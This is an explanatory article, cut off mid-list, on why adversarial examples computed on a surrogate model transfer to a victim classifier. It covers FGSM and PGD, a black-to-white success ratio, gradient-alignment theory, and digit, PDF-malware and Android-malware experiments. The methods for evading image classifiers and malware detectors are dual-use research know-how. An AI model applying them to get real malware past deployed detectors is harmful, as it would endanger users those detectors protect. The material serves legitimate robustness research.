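# Why attacks built on a surrogate model can approach white-box success, and when they fall short

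## Surrogate attacks and what it means to approach white-box success

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Adversarial examples are easiest to compute with access to the model's internals, but the owners of many deployed systems keep those private. In a surrogate attack, the attacker instead trains their own model for the same task (the surrogate), computes adversarial examples on it, and sends them to the model they want to fool (the victim). An example transfers if it fools the victim as well as the surrogate.

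Some surrogate attacks do almost as well as attacks computed on the victim model, while others barely work. The usual explanation for the successes is that two models that learn the same task well from the same kind of data end up with similar decision boundaries, and so similar weak points. To judge that explanation, we need a few definitions and an agreed way to measure "almost as well".

### Classifiers, loss and input gradients

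A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. The scores depend on the function's weights, written θ. A modern neural network has millions of weights or more.

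Training adjusts the weights θ step by step to reduce the average of a loss function L(θ, x, y) over a set of labelled examples. The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct label y a high score and large when it does not. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. A model generalises well if it also has low error on new data from the same distribution as its training data.

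An attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. To choose the change, the attacker uses the input gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change, as measured by a chosen norm. Image research mostly uses the max norm (ℓ∞), under which no pixel may change by more than ε. For example, a max-norm budget of 4/255 allows each pixel to change by up to four brightness levels on the 256-level scale of a standard image file. The ℓ₂ norm instead measures the straight-line length of the whole change.

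Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a maximisation problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, so they lower the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

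### Two basic attacks

Over a short distance the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the input: L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the right-hand side is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

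x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The method needs only one gradient computation per image, and it can be very effective because images have so many pixels. For a linear score w · x with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the signed step shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact for this kind of linear model, and with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

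Neural networks are only roughly linear, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which under the max norm pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The name is somewhat unfortunate because, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, an older iterative attack works in the same way, and Mądry's group added a random starting point within the budget.

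Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final loss values were similar, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will rarely do much better than PGD. This matters because a comparison with a white-box attack, one computed with full knowledge of the victim including its weights, is only as reliable as that attack is strong.

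### A surrogate attack, step by step

The idea did not begin with deep learning. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper first published in 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, and their experiment already contains the whole procedure:

1. Gather data. The attacker had 100 PDF files from the same distribution as the victim's training data, a fifth as many as the victim had trained on.
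2. Train the surrogate. The attacker fitted a classifier of the victim's type to those files, with the labels that the victim itself gave them. True labels led to similar results, because the victim classified almost all the files correctly.
3. Compute the perturbations on the surrogate. The attacker followed the gradient of the surrogate's score. It is easy to add objects to a PDF but hard to remove them without breaking the file, so the attack could only add keywords, up to a fixed number.
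4. Submit the altered files to the victim and count how many get past it.

An attacker with full knowledge of a linear detector could almost always evade it by adding five to ten keywords. An attacker with only the surrogate to work on evaded detection with a probability "only slightly lower". As *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) points out, the attacker trained the surrogate locally and has all of its parameters, so ordinary white-box methods can be applied to it directly in the third step.

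In that step, the attacker can either look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate or use the whole budget to make the surrogate as wrong as possible, and this choice affects transfer considerably. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, do the second, arguing that examples the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to fool the victim too. An example that has only just crossed the surrogate's boundary may still be on the correct side of the victim's.

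Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered transfer between deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that perturbations too faint to notice could change a network's answer, and that many of the same altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers. Some fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, although the researchers noted that one would naturally expect the exact pattern to be an accident of one training run. Among their models of handwritten digits, the share of one model's adversarial examples that another misclassified ranged from 2% to 87%. Reported transfer rates have continued to vary about that widely. Kurakin and colleagues put the range at a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the surrogate, the victim and the dataset.

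### What the attacker knows

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, divides an attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features (the form in which inputs reach the model), the learning algorithm with its architecture, and the trained weights. White-box, grey-box and black-box attacks differ in which of these the attacker has and which they must replace with a stand-in.

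| Attack | Training data | Features | Architecture and algorithm | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known |
| Grey-box, architecture known | similar data | known | known | surrogate's own |
| Grey-box, data known | known | known | guessed | surrogate's own |
| Black-box | similar data | known or guessed | guessed | surrogate's own |

Papers use the terms "grey-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. *Wild Patterns* classes an attacker who knows the features but neither the data nor the algorithm as grey-box, while Demontis and colleagues class the same attacker as black-box, even though Biggio and Roli co-wrote both papers. The table follows Demontis and colleagues. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of adversarial-example research, criticizes this inconsistency and recommends that papers state how much access they allow.

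Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target because, as Biggio and Roli observe, anyone who knows what a classifier is for also knows roughly what it was trained on. For example, a network that tells animals apart was trained on pictures of those animals. An attacker can therefore often get "the same kind of data" that the explanation of transfer relies on, though how similar the data must be is a separate question.

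An attacker who can send inputs to the victim and see its answers can use those answers as training labels. The surrogate then becomes a copy of that particular victim as well as a model for the same task. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports an attack of this sort, in which 84.24% of the adversarial examples fooled a network hosted by MetaMind. Against models hosted by Amazon and Google, the success rates were 96.19% and 88.94%. These success rates are high, but they are weak evidence that independently trained models share weaknesses, because the surrogates were trained on the victims' answers.

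*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 black-box attacks and sorts them by whether the attacker can query the victim, how detailed the victim's answers are, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. The review found that some papers could claim to beat earlier attacks only because those attacks had run with less information. Below, a black-box attack uses a surrogate model and makes no queries unless the text mentions them.

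### The black-to-white ratio

A success rate alone cannot show whether a surrogate attack approaches a white-box attack. A rate of 40% would be a poor result on a victim that a white-box attacker can fool every time, and an excellent one on a victim that resists half of all white-box attempts. The natural measure is a quotient:

black-to-white ratio = success rate of the surrogate attack on the victim ÷ success rate of the white-box attack on the same victim, at the same budget

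At a ratio of 1, the attacker loses nothing by not seeing the victim's weights. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio the normalised transfer attack success rate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes two measures that are easy to confuse with it. One divides losses instead of success rates. The other is the "fooling rate", the share of surrogate-fooling examples that also fool the victim. Calculating the fooling rate doesn't involve a white-box attack on the victim, so it can't show how close the surrogate attack came to white-box success.

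The ratio means little unless we fix the budget, the white-box attack in the denominator, and the treatment of inputs that the victim misclassifies even without an attack. The invented figures below show how much these choices affect the ratio. Each victim classifies 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong without any attack, and those 100 stay wrong under attack. The first three rows use the same surrogate and victim.

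| Invented case | Victim's errors, white-box attack | Victim's errors, surrogate attack | Ratio on all 1,000 images | Ratio on the 900 initially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 4/255, PGD as white-box attack | 820 | 280 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| ε = 4/255, FGSM as white-box attack | 460 | 280 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| ε = 16/255, PGD as white-box attack | 1,000 | 730 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Robust victim, ε = 4/255, PGD | 280 | 235 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

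Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increases the ratio from 0.25 to 0.70, with both models unchanged. The ratio rises partly because white-box success cannot exceed 100%, while the surrogate attack still has room to improve. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar effect in real networks. They split a set of handwritten digits into two halves, trained networks on each, and computed the smallest perturbations that fooled one network. Only 5% to 8% of these examples fooled a network trained on the other half. Enlarging the same perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the figure to between 22% and 50%. Random noise of the larger size caused under 3% error, so distortion alone does not explain the rise.

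Wang and colleagues warn that perturbations as large as 16/255, a common setting in transfer research, can damage an image's content so badly that many models fail on it, whether or not they share a weakness. Their main test uses untargeted attacks at 4/255.

The ratio depends just as much on the white-box attack. In the invented example, replacing PGD with the weaker FGSM in the denominator doubles the ratio from 0.25 to 0.50, although the surrogate attack has not improved. A defence can also inflate the ratio. Kurakin and colleagues describe gradient masking, in which a defence makes the victim's gradients useless but leaves its decision boundary roughly where it was. White-box gradient attacks then fail while examples from an undefended surrogate still succeed, and the ratio can even exceed 1, which is a sign that the white-box attack was too weak.

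Inputs that the victim already misclassifies count as successes for both attacks and so push the ratio towards 1. Leaving them out avoids this. Wang and colleagues go a little further and keep only inputs that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

The last row of the table is for a robust model, a victim that has undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples so that it resists them). Its ratio is the highest of the four, yet the surrogate attack fools it on only 135 of 900 images. A high ratio means that hiding the weights gives little protection, but the victim may still be hard to fool, so the success rates should appear next to the ratio.

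Published figures often allow only a rough estimate of how close transfer attacks come to white-box success. Mądry and colleagues report that their robust network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. The error rate was therefore 54% under the white-box attack and at most 36% under transfer attacks, a ratio of no more than about two thirds. Both error rates include mistakes the network makes without any attack.

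A victim does not have a single ratio either. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested every ordered pair among 60 detectors of faked images. It concludes that transfer depends on the combination of surrogate, attack and victim, and that a low success rate from one surrogate can hide weaknesses that another would expose.

### The hypothesis and its four links

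Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues gave the sharpest early statement of the claim in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They tested the hypothesis that if two models both have low error on a task and low robustness to adversarial examples, then adversarial examples computed on one will transfer to the other. They called this hypothesis pessimistic. If it held, an accurate model could be safe from black-box attacks only if it were also robust to white-box ones, and keeping the model secret would not protect it. Their tests showed that the hypothesis holds in some settings but not in general.

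Unlike the everyday argument, the hypothesis doesn't refer to training data or specify how often the examples transfer, so it could be true of two models whose black-to-white ratio is far below 1. The everyday argument also supplies a mechanism with four links, each of which can fail while the others hold: the same data gives similar functions, similar functions have nearby boundaries, nearby boundaries mean shared perturbations, and an attack on the surrogate finds those perturbations.

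Learning similar functions from the same data is close to what it means to generalise. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear classifier learns approximately the same weights from different subsets of a training set, and that neural networks resemble such a classifier closely enough to share its weaknesses. Models may also learn the same non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on real data but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Low error by itself guarantees only that the two models mostly agree on inputs like those in the data.

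Two classifiers can compute similar functions, and even agree on every test image, yet have different boundaries in the space between and around the images. Adversarial examples can fall in that space because they need not resemble the data. Biggio and colleagues noted in 2013 that training hardly constrains a classifier's score where there is little or no training data, so an attacker whose example ends up there cannot be confident that it will fool the victim.

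When two models have nearby boundaries, a perturbation that fools one will also fool the other only if the budget is large enough to cross both. Suppose that, in some direction from an input, the surrogate's boundary lies at distance 1.0 and the victim's at 1.3. A perturbation of size 1.05 in that direction fools only the surrogate, while one of size 2.0 fools both, provided that neither model's answer has changed back by then. The gap between the boundaries therefore has to be small compared with the budget left after crossing the surrogate's boundary. This fits the jump in transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their perturbations.

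Even when a perturbation exists that would fool both the surrogate and the victim, the attacker still has to find it. PGD increases the surrogate's loss, and part of that increase may come from exploiting quirks that the victim lacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, gives an example that uses ResNet-50, a common image network, as the surrogate, with a budget of 16/255. A single FGSM step fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%. But on a different network, VGG-16, the ten steps succeeded on only 36.5% of images, compared with 54.6% for the single step. How much of an attack transfers depends partly on gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients, because the attacker has only the surrogate's gradient to follow.

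## Gradient alignment: how much of the white-box effect a surrogate recovers

To a first approximation, gradient alignment is the share of the white-box increase in loss that a surrogate attack achieves. Demontis and colleagues derived this result and tested it on handwritten digits and Android malware. The success rate also depends on the perturbation budget, so an attack built on a modestly aligned surrogate can sometimes succeed as often as a white-box attack.

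### The derivation

Write g for the victim's input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) and ĝ for the surrogate's gradient at the same input and label. The attacker knows ĝ but not g. For an ℓ₂ budget ε, the derivation takes four steps:

1. Linearise the victim's loss, as in the derivation of FGSM. A small perturbation δ raises it by about δ · g.
2. Find the best perturbation for the surrogate. By the same approximation, the surrogate's loss rises by δ · ĝ. Among all perturbations no longer than ε, the one that makes this product largest points straight along ĝ and uses the whole budget: δ̂ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂.
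3. Apply that perturbation to the victim. The victim's loss rises by δ̂ · g = ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖₂.
4. Rewrite the dot product as ĝ · g = ‖ĝ‖₂ ‖g‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels, which leaves:

gain from the surrogate attack ≈ ε ‖g‖₂ cos φ

A white-box attacker follows g, so the angle is zero and the gain is ε ‖g‖₂. Dividing the surrogate attack's gain by this one leaves cos φ. With a cosine of 0.6, the surrogate attack raises the victim's loss 60% as much as a white-box attack does. With a cosine of 0, it doesn't change the loss, and with a negative cosine, it lowers the loss and makes the victim less likely to err.

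Even a small cosine between two models' gradients can reflect shared structure. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in magnitude, which is roughly 0.04 for a digit image of 784 pixels. Two digit classifiers whose gradients have a cosine of 0.3 therefore share a good deal of structure, even though an attacker who uses one as a surrogate for the other loses 70% of the white-box gain.

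The same principle holds for other norms, but the cosine is no longer the exact ratio. Under the max norm, the white-box gain is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. A surrogate attacker who applies FGSM gains on pixels where g and ĝ have the same sign and loses on the rest. If the pixels with matching signs make up a share A of that sum, the attack keeps 2A − 1 of the white-box gain, so a share of 80% keeps 60%. Under the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the few features with the largest surrogate gradients, and the attack works well if those features also have the most effect on the victim's loss.

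### The victim's gradient and the surrogate's variance

The formula's second factor, ‖g‖₂, depends only on the victim. Every attack raises the victim's loss more when its input gradient is longer, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. This factor cancels from the ratio of gains but still affects both success rates.

Gradient length depends on regularisation, a training penalty on large weights or other complexity. For each of the five learning algorithms that Demontis and colleagues could attack directly, the more strongly regularised version had shorter gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Both versions had similar accuracy on unaltered digits.

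Gradient lengths are not comparable across learning algorithms. Weakly regularised logistic regression had the longest gradients in the digit experiment, but it was not the most vulnerable model. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes its gradient ten times as long without moving its decision boundary. Vulnerability depends on the gradient's length relative to how far the loss must rise before the prediction changes.

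The third quantity in the account is the variance of the surrogate's loss across training samples. If θ̂ stands for the surrogate's weights, the variance at an attack point (x, y) is

V(x, y) = E[L(θ̂, x, y)²] − (E[L(θ̂, x, y)])²

where the average E runs over different training sets from the same distribution. A many-step attack climbs towards a peak of the surrogate's loss. If V is large, the peak may exist only because of the particular sample on which the attacker trained. The victim trained on another sample and may have no peak there. Demontis and colleagues estimated V from ten training sets and found that, within each learning algorithm, surrogates with higher variance transferred less well.

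The attacker can estimate V by retraining the surrogate, but cannot measure the cosine without the victim's gradient, so they can only look for a stable surrogate and hope that it is also well aligned. Later work on choosing surrogates develops this idea in terms of the smoothness of the loss.

### Why partial alignment can give full success

The cosine compares gains in loss, while the black-to-white ratio compares success rates. The two are related through the victim's margin on each input, which is how much the loss must rise before the answer becomes wrong. In the two-class experiments of Demontis and colleagues, a classifier gives a single score f(x), the label y is +1 or −1, and the attack loss is −y · f(x). The answer is wrong when this loss is above zero, so a correctly classified image with y · f(x) = 0.7 has a loss of −0.7 and a margin of 0.7.

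Suppose a victim's margins are spread evenly from 0 to 2, its gradient has length 1 everywhere, and the cosine between its gradient and the surrogate's is always 0.6. An attack succeeds on every image whose margin is smaller than the gain.

| Budget | White-box gain | White-box success | Surrogate gain | Surrogate success | Black-to-white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.60 | 30% | 0.60 |
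| 2 | 2.0 | 100% | 1.20 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 3.4 | 3.4 | 100% | 2.04 | 100% | 1.00 |

The surrogate gradient's alignment with the victim's is the same in all three rows. At a budget of 3.4, however, the white-box attack raises the loss far more than it needs to. The surrogate attack achieves 60% of that increase, which still exceeds the largest margin, so it no longer fails on any input where the white-box attack succeeds.

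Under this linear approximation, a surrogate attack with budget ε has the same effect as a white-box attack with budget ε cos φ. The surrogate attacker therefore needs 1/cos φ times the budget to match a white-box attacker, which is about 1.7 times for a cosine of 0.6 and 7 times for a cosine of 0.14. If the cosine is zero or negative, no budget is large enough.

The ratio equals the cosine in the first two rows only because the invented margins are evenly spread. If few images were close to the boundary, so that the share with a margin below m was (m/2)², a budget of 1 would give 25% white-box success but only 9% transfer, a ratio of 0.36. If many images were close to the boundary, the ratio would be higher than the cosine. A ratio measured at a single budget therefore depends on the victim's margins as well as its alignment with the surrogate.

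### The test on handwritten digits

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each victim on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. The attacker sent no queries and did not use the victim's answers as labels, so any resemblance between the models came from the task and the data distribution. The researchers attacked 1,000 test images and repeated the experiment ten times with new splits of the data.

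The surrogates were five kinds of classifier with usable gradients: linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the widest possible gap; SVMs with curved boundaries; logistic regression; ridge classifiers, which fit the labels by penalised least squares; and neural networks with two hidden layers. Each kind had a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Random forests, which take a vote among decision trees, served only as victims because they have no gradient to follow.

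Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the budgets were ℓ₂ distances of up to 5. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, a budget of 1 changes each pixel by about 0.04 and a budget of 5 by about 0.18. The attacks took many steps, so the experiment tested whether a one-step approximation can predict the effect of a stronger attack.

Gradient alignment largely predicted the black-to-white ratio across the pairs of surrogate and victim, with a correlation of 0.91 at ε = 1. It also predicted how closely the surrogate's perturbations resembled the white-box ones, with a correlation of 0.99 at ε = 5. The evidence is somewhat narrow, since the hundred pairs come from only ten kinds of model on one two-class task.

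The effect of the budget is clear in one pair, with the weakly regularised neural network as the victim and the strongly regularised one as the surrogate. The cosine similarity between their gradients was 0.68.

| Budget ε | Victim's error, white-box attack | Victim's error, surrogate attack | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

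The errors include about 1% of digits that the victim misclassified without any attack. At ε = 1 the ratio is well below the cosine, as expected if few digits lie close to the boundary. At ε = 5 both attacks succeed on every digit, so testing only that budget would have shown no benefit from knowing the weights.

The linear SVMs allow a stricter test because their scores are linear functions of the pixels, which makes the approximation in the derivation exact apart from the limits on pixel values. If the account is right, the error should depend on the cosine multiplied by the budget, whichever surrogate the attacker used. The figures below are for attacks on the weakly regularised SVM, which misclassified 3% of digits without an attack.

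| Surrogate | Cosine | Budget ε | Cosine × budget | Victim's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, weakly regularised | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| SVM, weakly regularised | 0.14 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| SVM, strongly regularised | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Ridge, weakly regularised | 0.12 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Neural network, strongly regularised | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| SVM, strongly regularised | 0.32 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
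| SVM, weakly regularised | 0.14 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| None (white-box attack) | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The errors follow the product closely. A ridge classifier with a budget of 5 and a neural network with a budget of 2 both have a product of 0.60, and they do about equally well.

The same table shows that similar training does not always produce similar weaknesses. The weakly regularised SVM had a cosine of only 0.14 with another SVM of the same type and settings, trained on different digits from the same collection. Both were about 97% accurate. At ε = 1, a white-box attack raised the victim's error to 96%, while an attack through the other SVM raised it to only 9%. Two strongly regularised SVMs, which were about as accurate, had a cosine of 0.88, and an attack through one raised the other's error to 14%, compared with 19% for a white-box attack. Accurate models trained on the same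 data distribution could therefore align very well or very poorly, depending on regularisation.

Random forests were an exception. They misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits, but at ε = 1 attacks from each surrogate raised their error to between 43% and 54%. Demontis and colleagues found fragile rules in the trees. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ₂ attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to change the result of some rule on every path through a tree. This kind of transfer probably has little to do with any resemblance between the forest and the surrogate.

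### Surrogates with a fifth of the data

The researchers repeated the attacks with surrogates trained on only 20% of the surrogate data, or 1,180 images. The table gives the average error over all twelve victims at ε = 2 for some of these surrogates.

| Surrogate | Average victim error, 1,180 images | Average victim error, 5,900 images |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, strongly regularised | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| SVM, weakly regularised | 0.41 | 0.22 |
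| Logistic regression, weakly regularised | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Ridge, weakly regularised | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Neural network, strongly regularised | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Neural network, weakly regularised | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Most surrogates lost little of the white-box effect. The strongly regularised neural network lost the most, but still kept nearly nine tenths of it. Surrogate attacks therefore take little effort to prepare, at least for a task this simple.

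The weakly regularised SVM transferred better with less data at every budget: 0.16 against 0.12 at ε = 1, 0.41 against 0.22 at ε = 2, and 0.91 against 0.73 at ε = 5. This is likely because the smaller sample acts like stronger regularisation. An SVM usually minimises a penalty, the squared length of its weight vector, plus a constant C times the summed errors on the training images. With C fixed, training on a fifth as many images reduces the weight of the errors relative to the penalty. Weakly regularised logistic regression makes the same kind of trade-off and showed the same reversal, which fits this explanation.

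### A weaker relationship on Android malware

The malware experiment used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is described by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. As in the PDF attack, the attacker could only add features, up to a fixed number. An attack succeeded if a malicious app passed as legitimate when the detector's threshold was set to allow false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate apps.

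Here the correlation between alignment and the black-to-white ratio was 0.69 with a budget of five added features. Attacking the weakly regularised neural network through the strongly regularised one showed the same pattern as on the digits. The gradient cosine was 0.46, and the surrogate attack evaded detection 27%, 58% and 89% of the time with 5, 10 and 30 added features, compared with 57%, 83% and 100% for the white-box attack.

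The formula fits some pairs with almost perpendicular gradients better than others. The same surrogate had a cosine of 0.03 with the weakly regularised ridge detector, and the attack transferred poorly, as the formula predicts. Even with 30 added features, it raised the detector's miss rate only from 8% to 13%, while a white-box attack evaded the detector every time. But when the weakly regularised ridge detector was the surrogate and the weakly regularised SVM the victim, adding only five features raised the miss rate from 13% to 38%, even though the cosine was just 0.04.

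The kind of budget probably explains much of the difference. The cosine is computed over all 5,000 features, but the attacker adds only five and cannot add a feature that the app already has. Two detectors can differ on most features and still match on a few that make an app look harmless. The same budget made random forests much harder to fool than they were on digits, because so few changes seldom affect enough of the trees.

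### Where the linear account fails

Deep networks are not linear over the distances that attacks cover. The usual way to bound the error is to assume that a loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance moved. The true gain from a surrogate attack of length ε then lies within βε²/2 of the linear estimate:

ε ‖g‖₂ cos φ − βε²/2 ≤ gain ≤ ε ‖g‖₂ cos φ + βε²/2

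The linear part grows with ε and the possible error with ε², so the cosine at the starting point predicts the gain less accurately as the budget grows. The error also matters more when alignment is low. With a gradient of length 1, β = 0.2 and ε = 1, a cosine of 0.6 guarantees a gain between 0.5 and 0.7. With a cosine of 0.1, the gain could be between 0 and 0.2, and curvature matters as much as alignment.

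*TRS* (2021) includes such a curvature term in upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer. As the losses become smoother, the bounds get closer and the cosine becomes more informative. *TRS* also notes that two classifiers can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere while their decision boundaries lie arbitrarily close, if the boundaries are jagged enough. The lower bound uses the smallest cosine over all inputs, so it guarantees little for networks whose gradients are nearly perpendicular on even a few inputs.

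In the digit experiment, longer perturbations in a poorly aligned direction raised the error more than the linear formula predicts. When the victim was the weakly regularised neural network, a white-box attack at ε = 1 raised its error to 31%. Two surrogate attacks with about the same product of cosine and budget raised it further, to 43% using strongly regularised logistic regression with a budget of 2, and to 57% using the weakly regularised ridge classifier with a budget of 5.

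For larger networks, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured alignment and transfer between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 victim on CIFAR-10. The average cosine between their gradients was only 0.141, yet untargeted attacks fooled the victim on 42.3% of images at a max-norm budget of 4/255, 71.4% at 8/255 and 90.6% at 16/255. The effect in the margin example may partly explain this, because an ordinary network's margins are small compared with these budgets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the gradients of ordinary networks are often even closer to perpendicular, although *RobustBlack* (2024) found that robust victims align better with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones.

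Zhang and colleagues also compared surrogates trained in many different ways. Against a ResNet-50 victim on CIFAR-10, the success rate's correlation with the cosine fell from 0.912 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.759 at 16/255, while its correlation with the smoothness of the surrogate's loss rose from 0.540 to 0.753. We would expect this from the curvature term. For a DenseNet-121 victim on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, however, the correlation with the cosine stayed at about 0.85 at all three budgets.

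Attacks can transfer even when the average gradient alignment is negative. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of simulated fly visual systems, included six ordinary convolutional networks for comparison. Networks of the same size that differed only in their random starting point had a mean gradient cosine of −0.08. Perturbations just large enough to fool the surrogate transferred 29% of the time, and those with a fixed, common budget transferred 50% of the time. If the loss were linear and every input had a cosine of −0.08, these attacks would not transfer, but some inputs may be well aligned despite the negative average. The comparison also involves only two networks of each size.

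The cosine at the unaltered input describes only the first step of an attack, and a many-step attack may end up far from the direction in which it began. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examined a technique that randomly resizes the image before each gradient computation. On ImageNet, the technique changed the attack's outcome for only some images, and its effect on alignment at the unaltered input did not distinguish those images from the rest.

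A small test in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no significant correlation between alignment at the unaltered input and the damage from transferred attacks (0.20, p = 0.70). Transferred attacks affected two victim models whose measured alignment with the surrogate was no better than chance. The test covered so few pairs of models that it is only weak evidence against the digit experiment, and the authors suspected that a poorly fitted surrogate had distorted their measurements.

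Attempts to prevent transfer by making gradients perpendicular provide stronger evidence. *TRS* trained ensembles, groups of networks that decide jointly, with a penalty on the cosine between their members' gradients. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained with only this penalty kept 56.1% accuracy under a single-step FGSM attack with a max-norm budget of 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Fifty steps of PGD with half that budget reduced its accuracy to zero. Adding a penalty that kept gradients small throughout a neighbourhood of each training image raised accuracy under the same PGD attack to 50.5%. These were white-box attacks on the whole ensemble, but *TRS* also measured transfer between members and found that an earlier method, which likewise penalised gradient similarity without enforcing smoothness, had not reduced it.

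Under the linear formula, the ratio also cannot exceed 1, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Higher ratios do occur, for example with gradient masking, but only when the white-box attack is too weak. An attacker who knows the victim's weights can still train a surrogate and submit its adversarial examples, so knowing the weights is never a disadvantage. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a related warning sign, which is that one-step attacks beat many-step ones, probably because the many-step attack is stuck at a poor local optimum.

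No surrogate attack beat the white-box attack in the digit and malware tests above. But Demontis and colleagues found that surrogate attacks could do better in poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the input. With a fifth of the training data poisoned, a white-box attack raised the error of a strongly regularised SVM from 4% to 9%, while poisoned digits computed on a strongly regularised logistic regression surrogate raised it to 26%. The researchers attribute this to the smoother surrogate, which can lead the attacker to a better optimum of the victim's own objective.

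Adversarial training against single-step attacks can produce the same reversal for altered inputs. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that an ImageNet network trained this way made more errors on single-step attacks computed on other networks than on those computed on the network itself. The network's loss curved sharply near the data points, so the gradient there did not give an attacker the true direction of steepest ascent. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the white-box attack stronger on every model in the study.

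## How close the decision boundaries of separately trained models lie

Gradient alignment predicts how far an attack raises the victim's loss, but the attack succeeds only if the altered input crosses the victim's decision boundary. Nobody can compute that boundary in full for a deep network. Even for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels, so the boundary is a folded surface of 783 dimensions. Researchers therefore measure it along chosen lines or across chosen planes. The result can depend on which lines or planes they choose, because two models' boundaries may coincide along some lines and lie far apart along others.

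### Distances along a line

Tramèr and colleagues start at a test input x and move in a straight line until the model's answer changes. For a direction d of length 1, the minimum distance is

MinDist(f, x, d) = the smallest t > 0 for which f(x + t·d) ≠ f(x)

The inter-boundary distance is the gap between two models' boundaries along the same line:

InterDist(f₁, f₂, x, d) = |MinDist(f₁, x, d) − MinDist(f₂, x, d)|

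They used three directions:

- towards another class, meaning the nearest test input with a different label;
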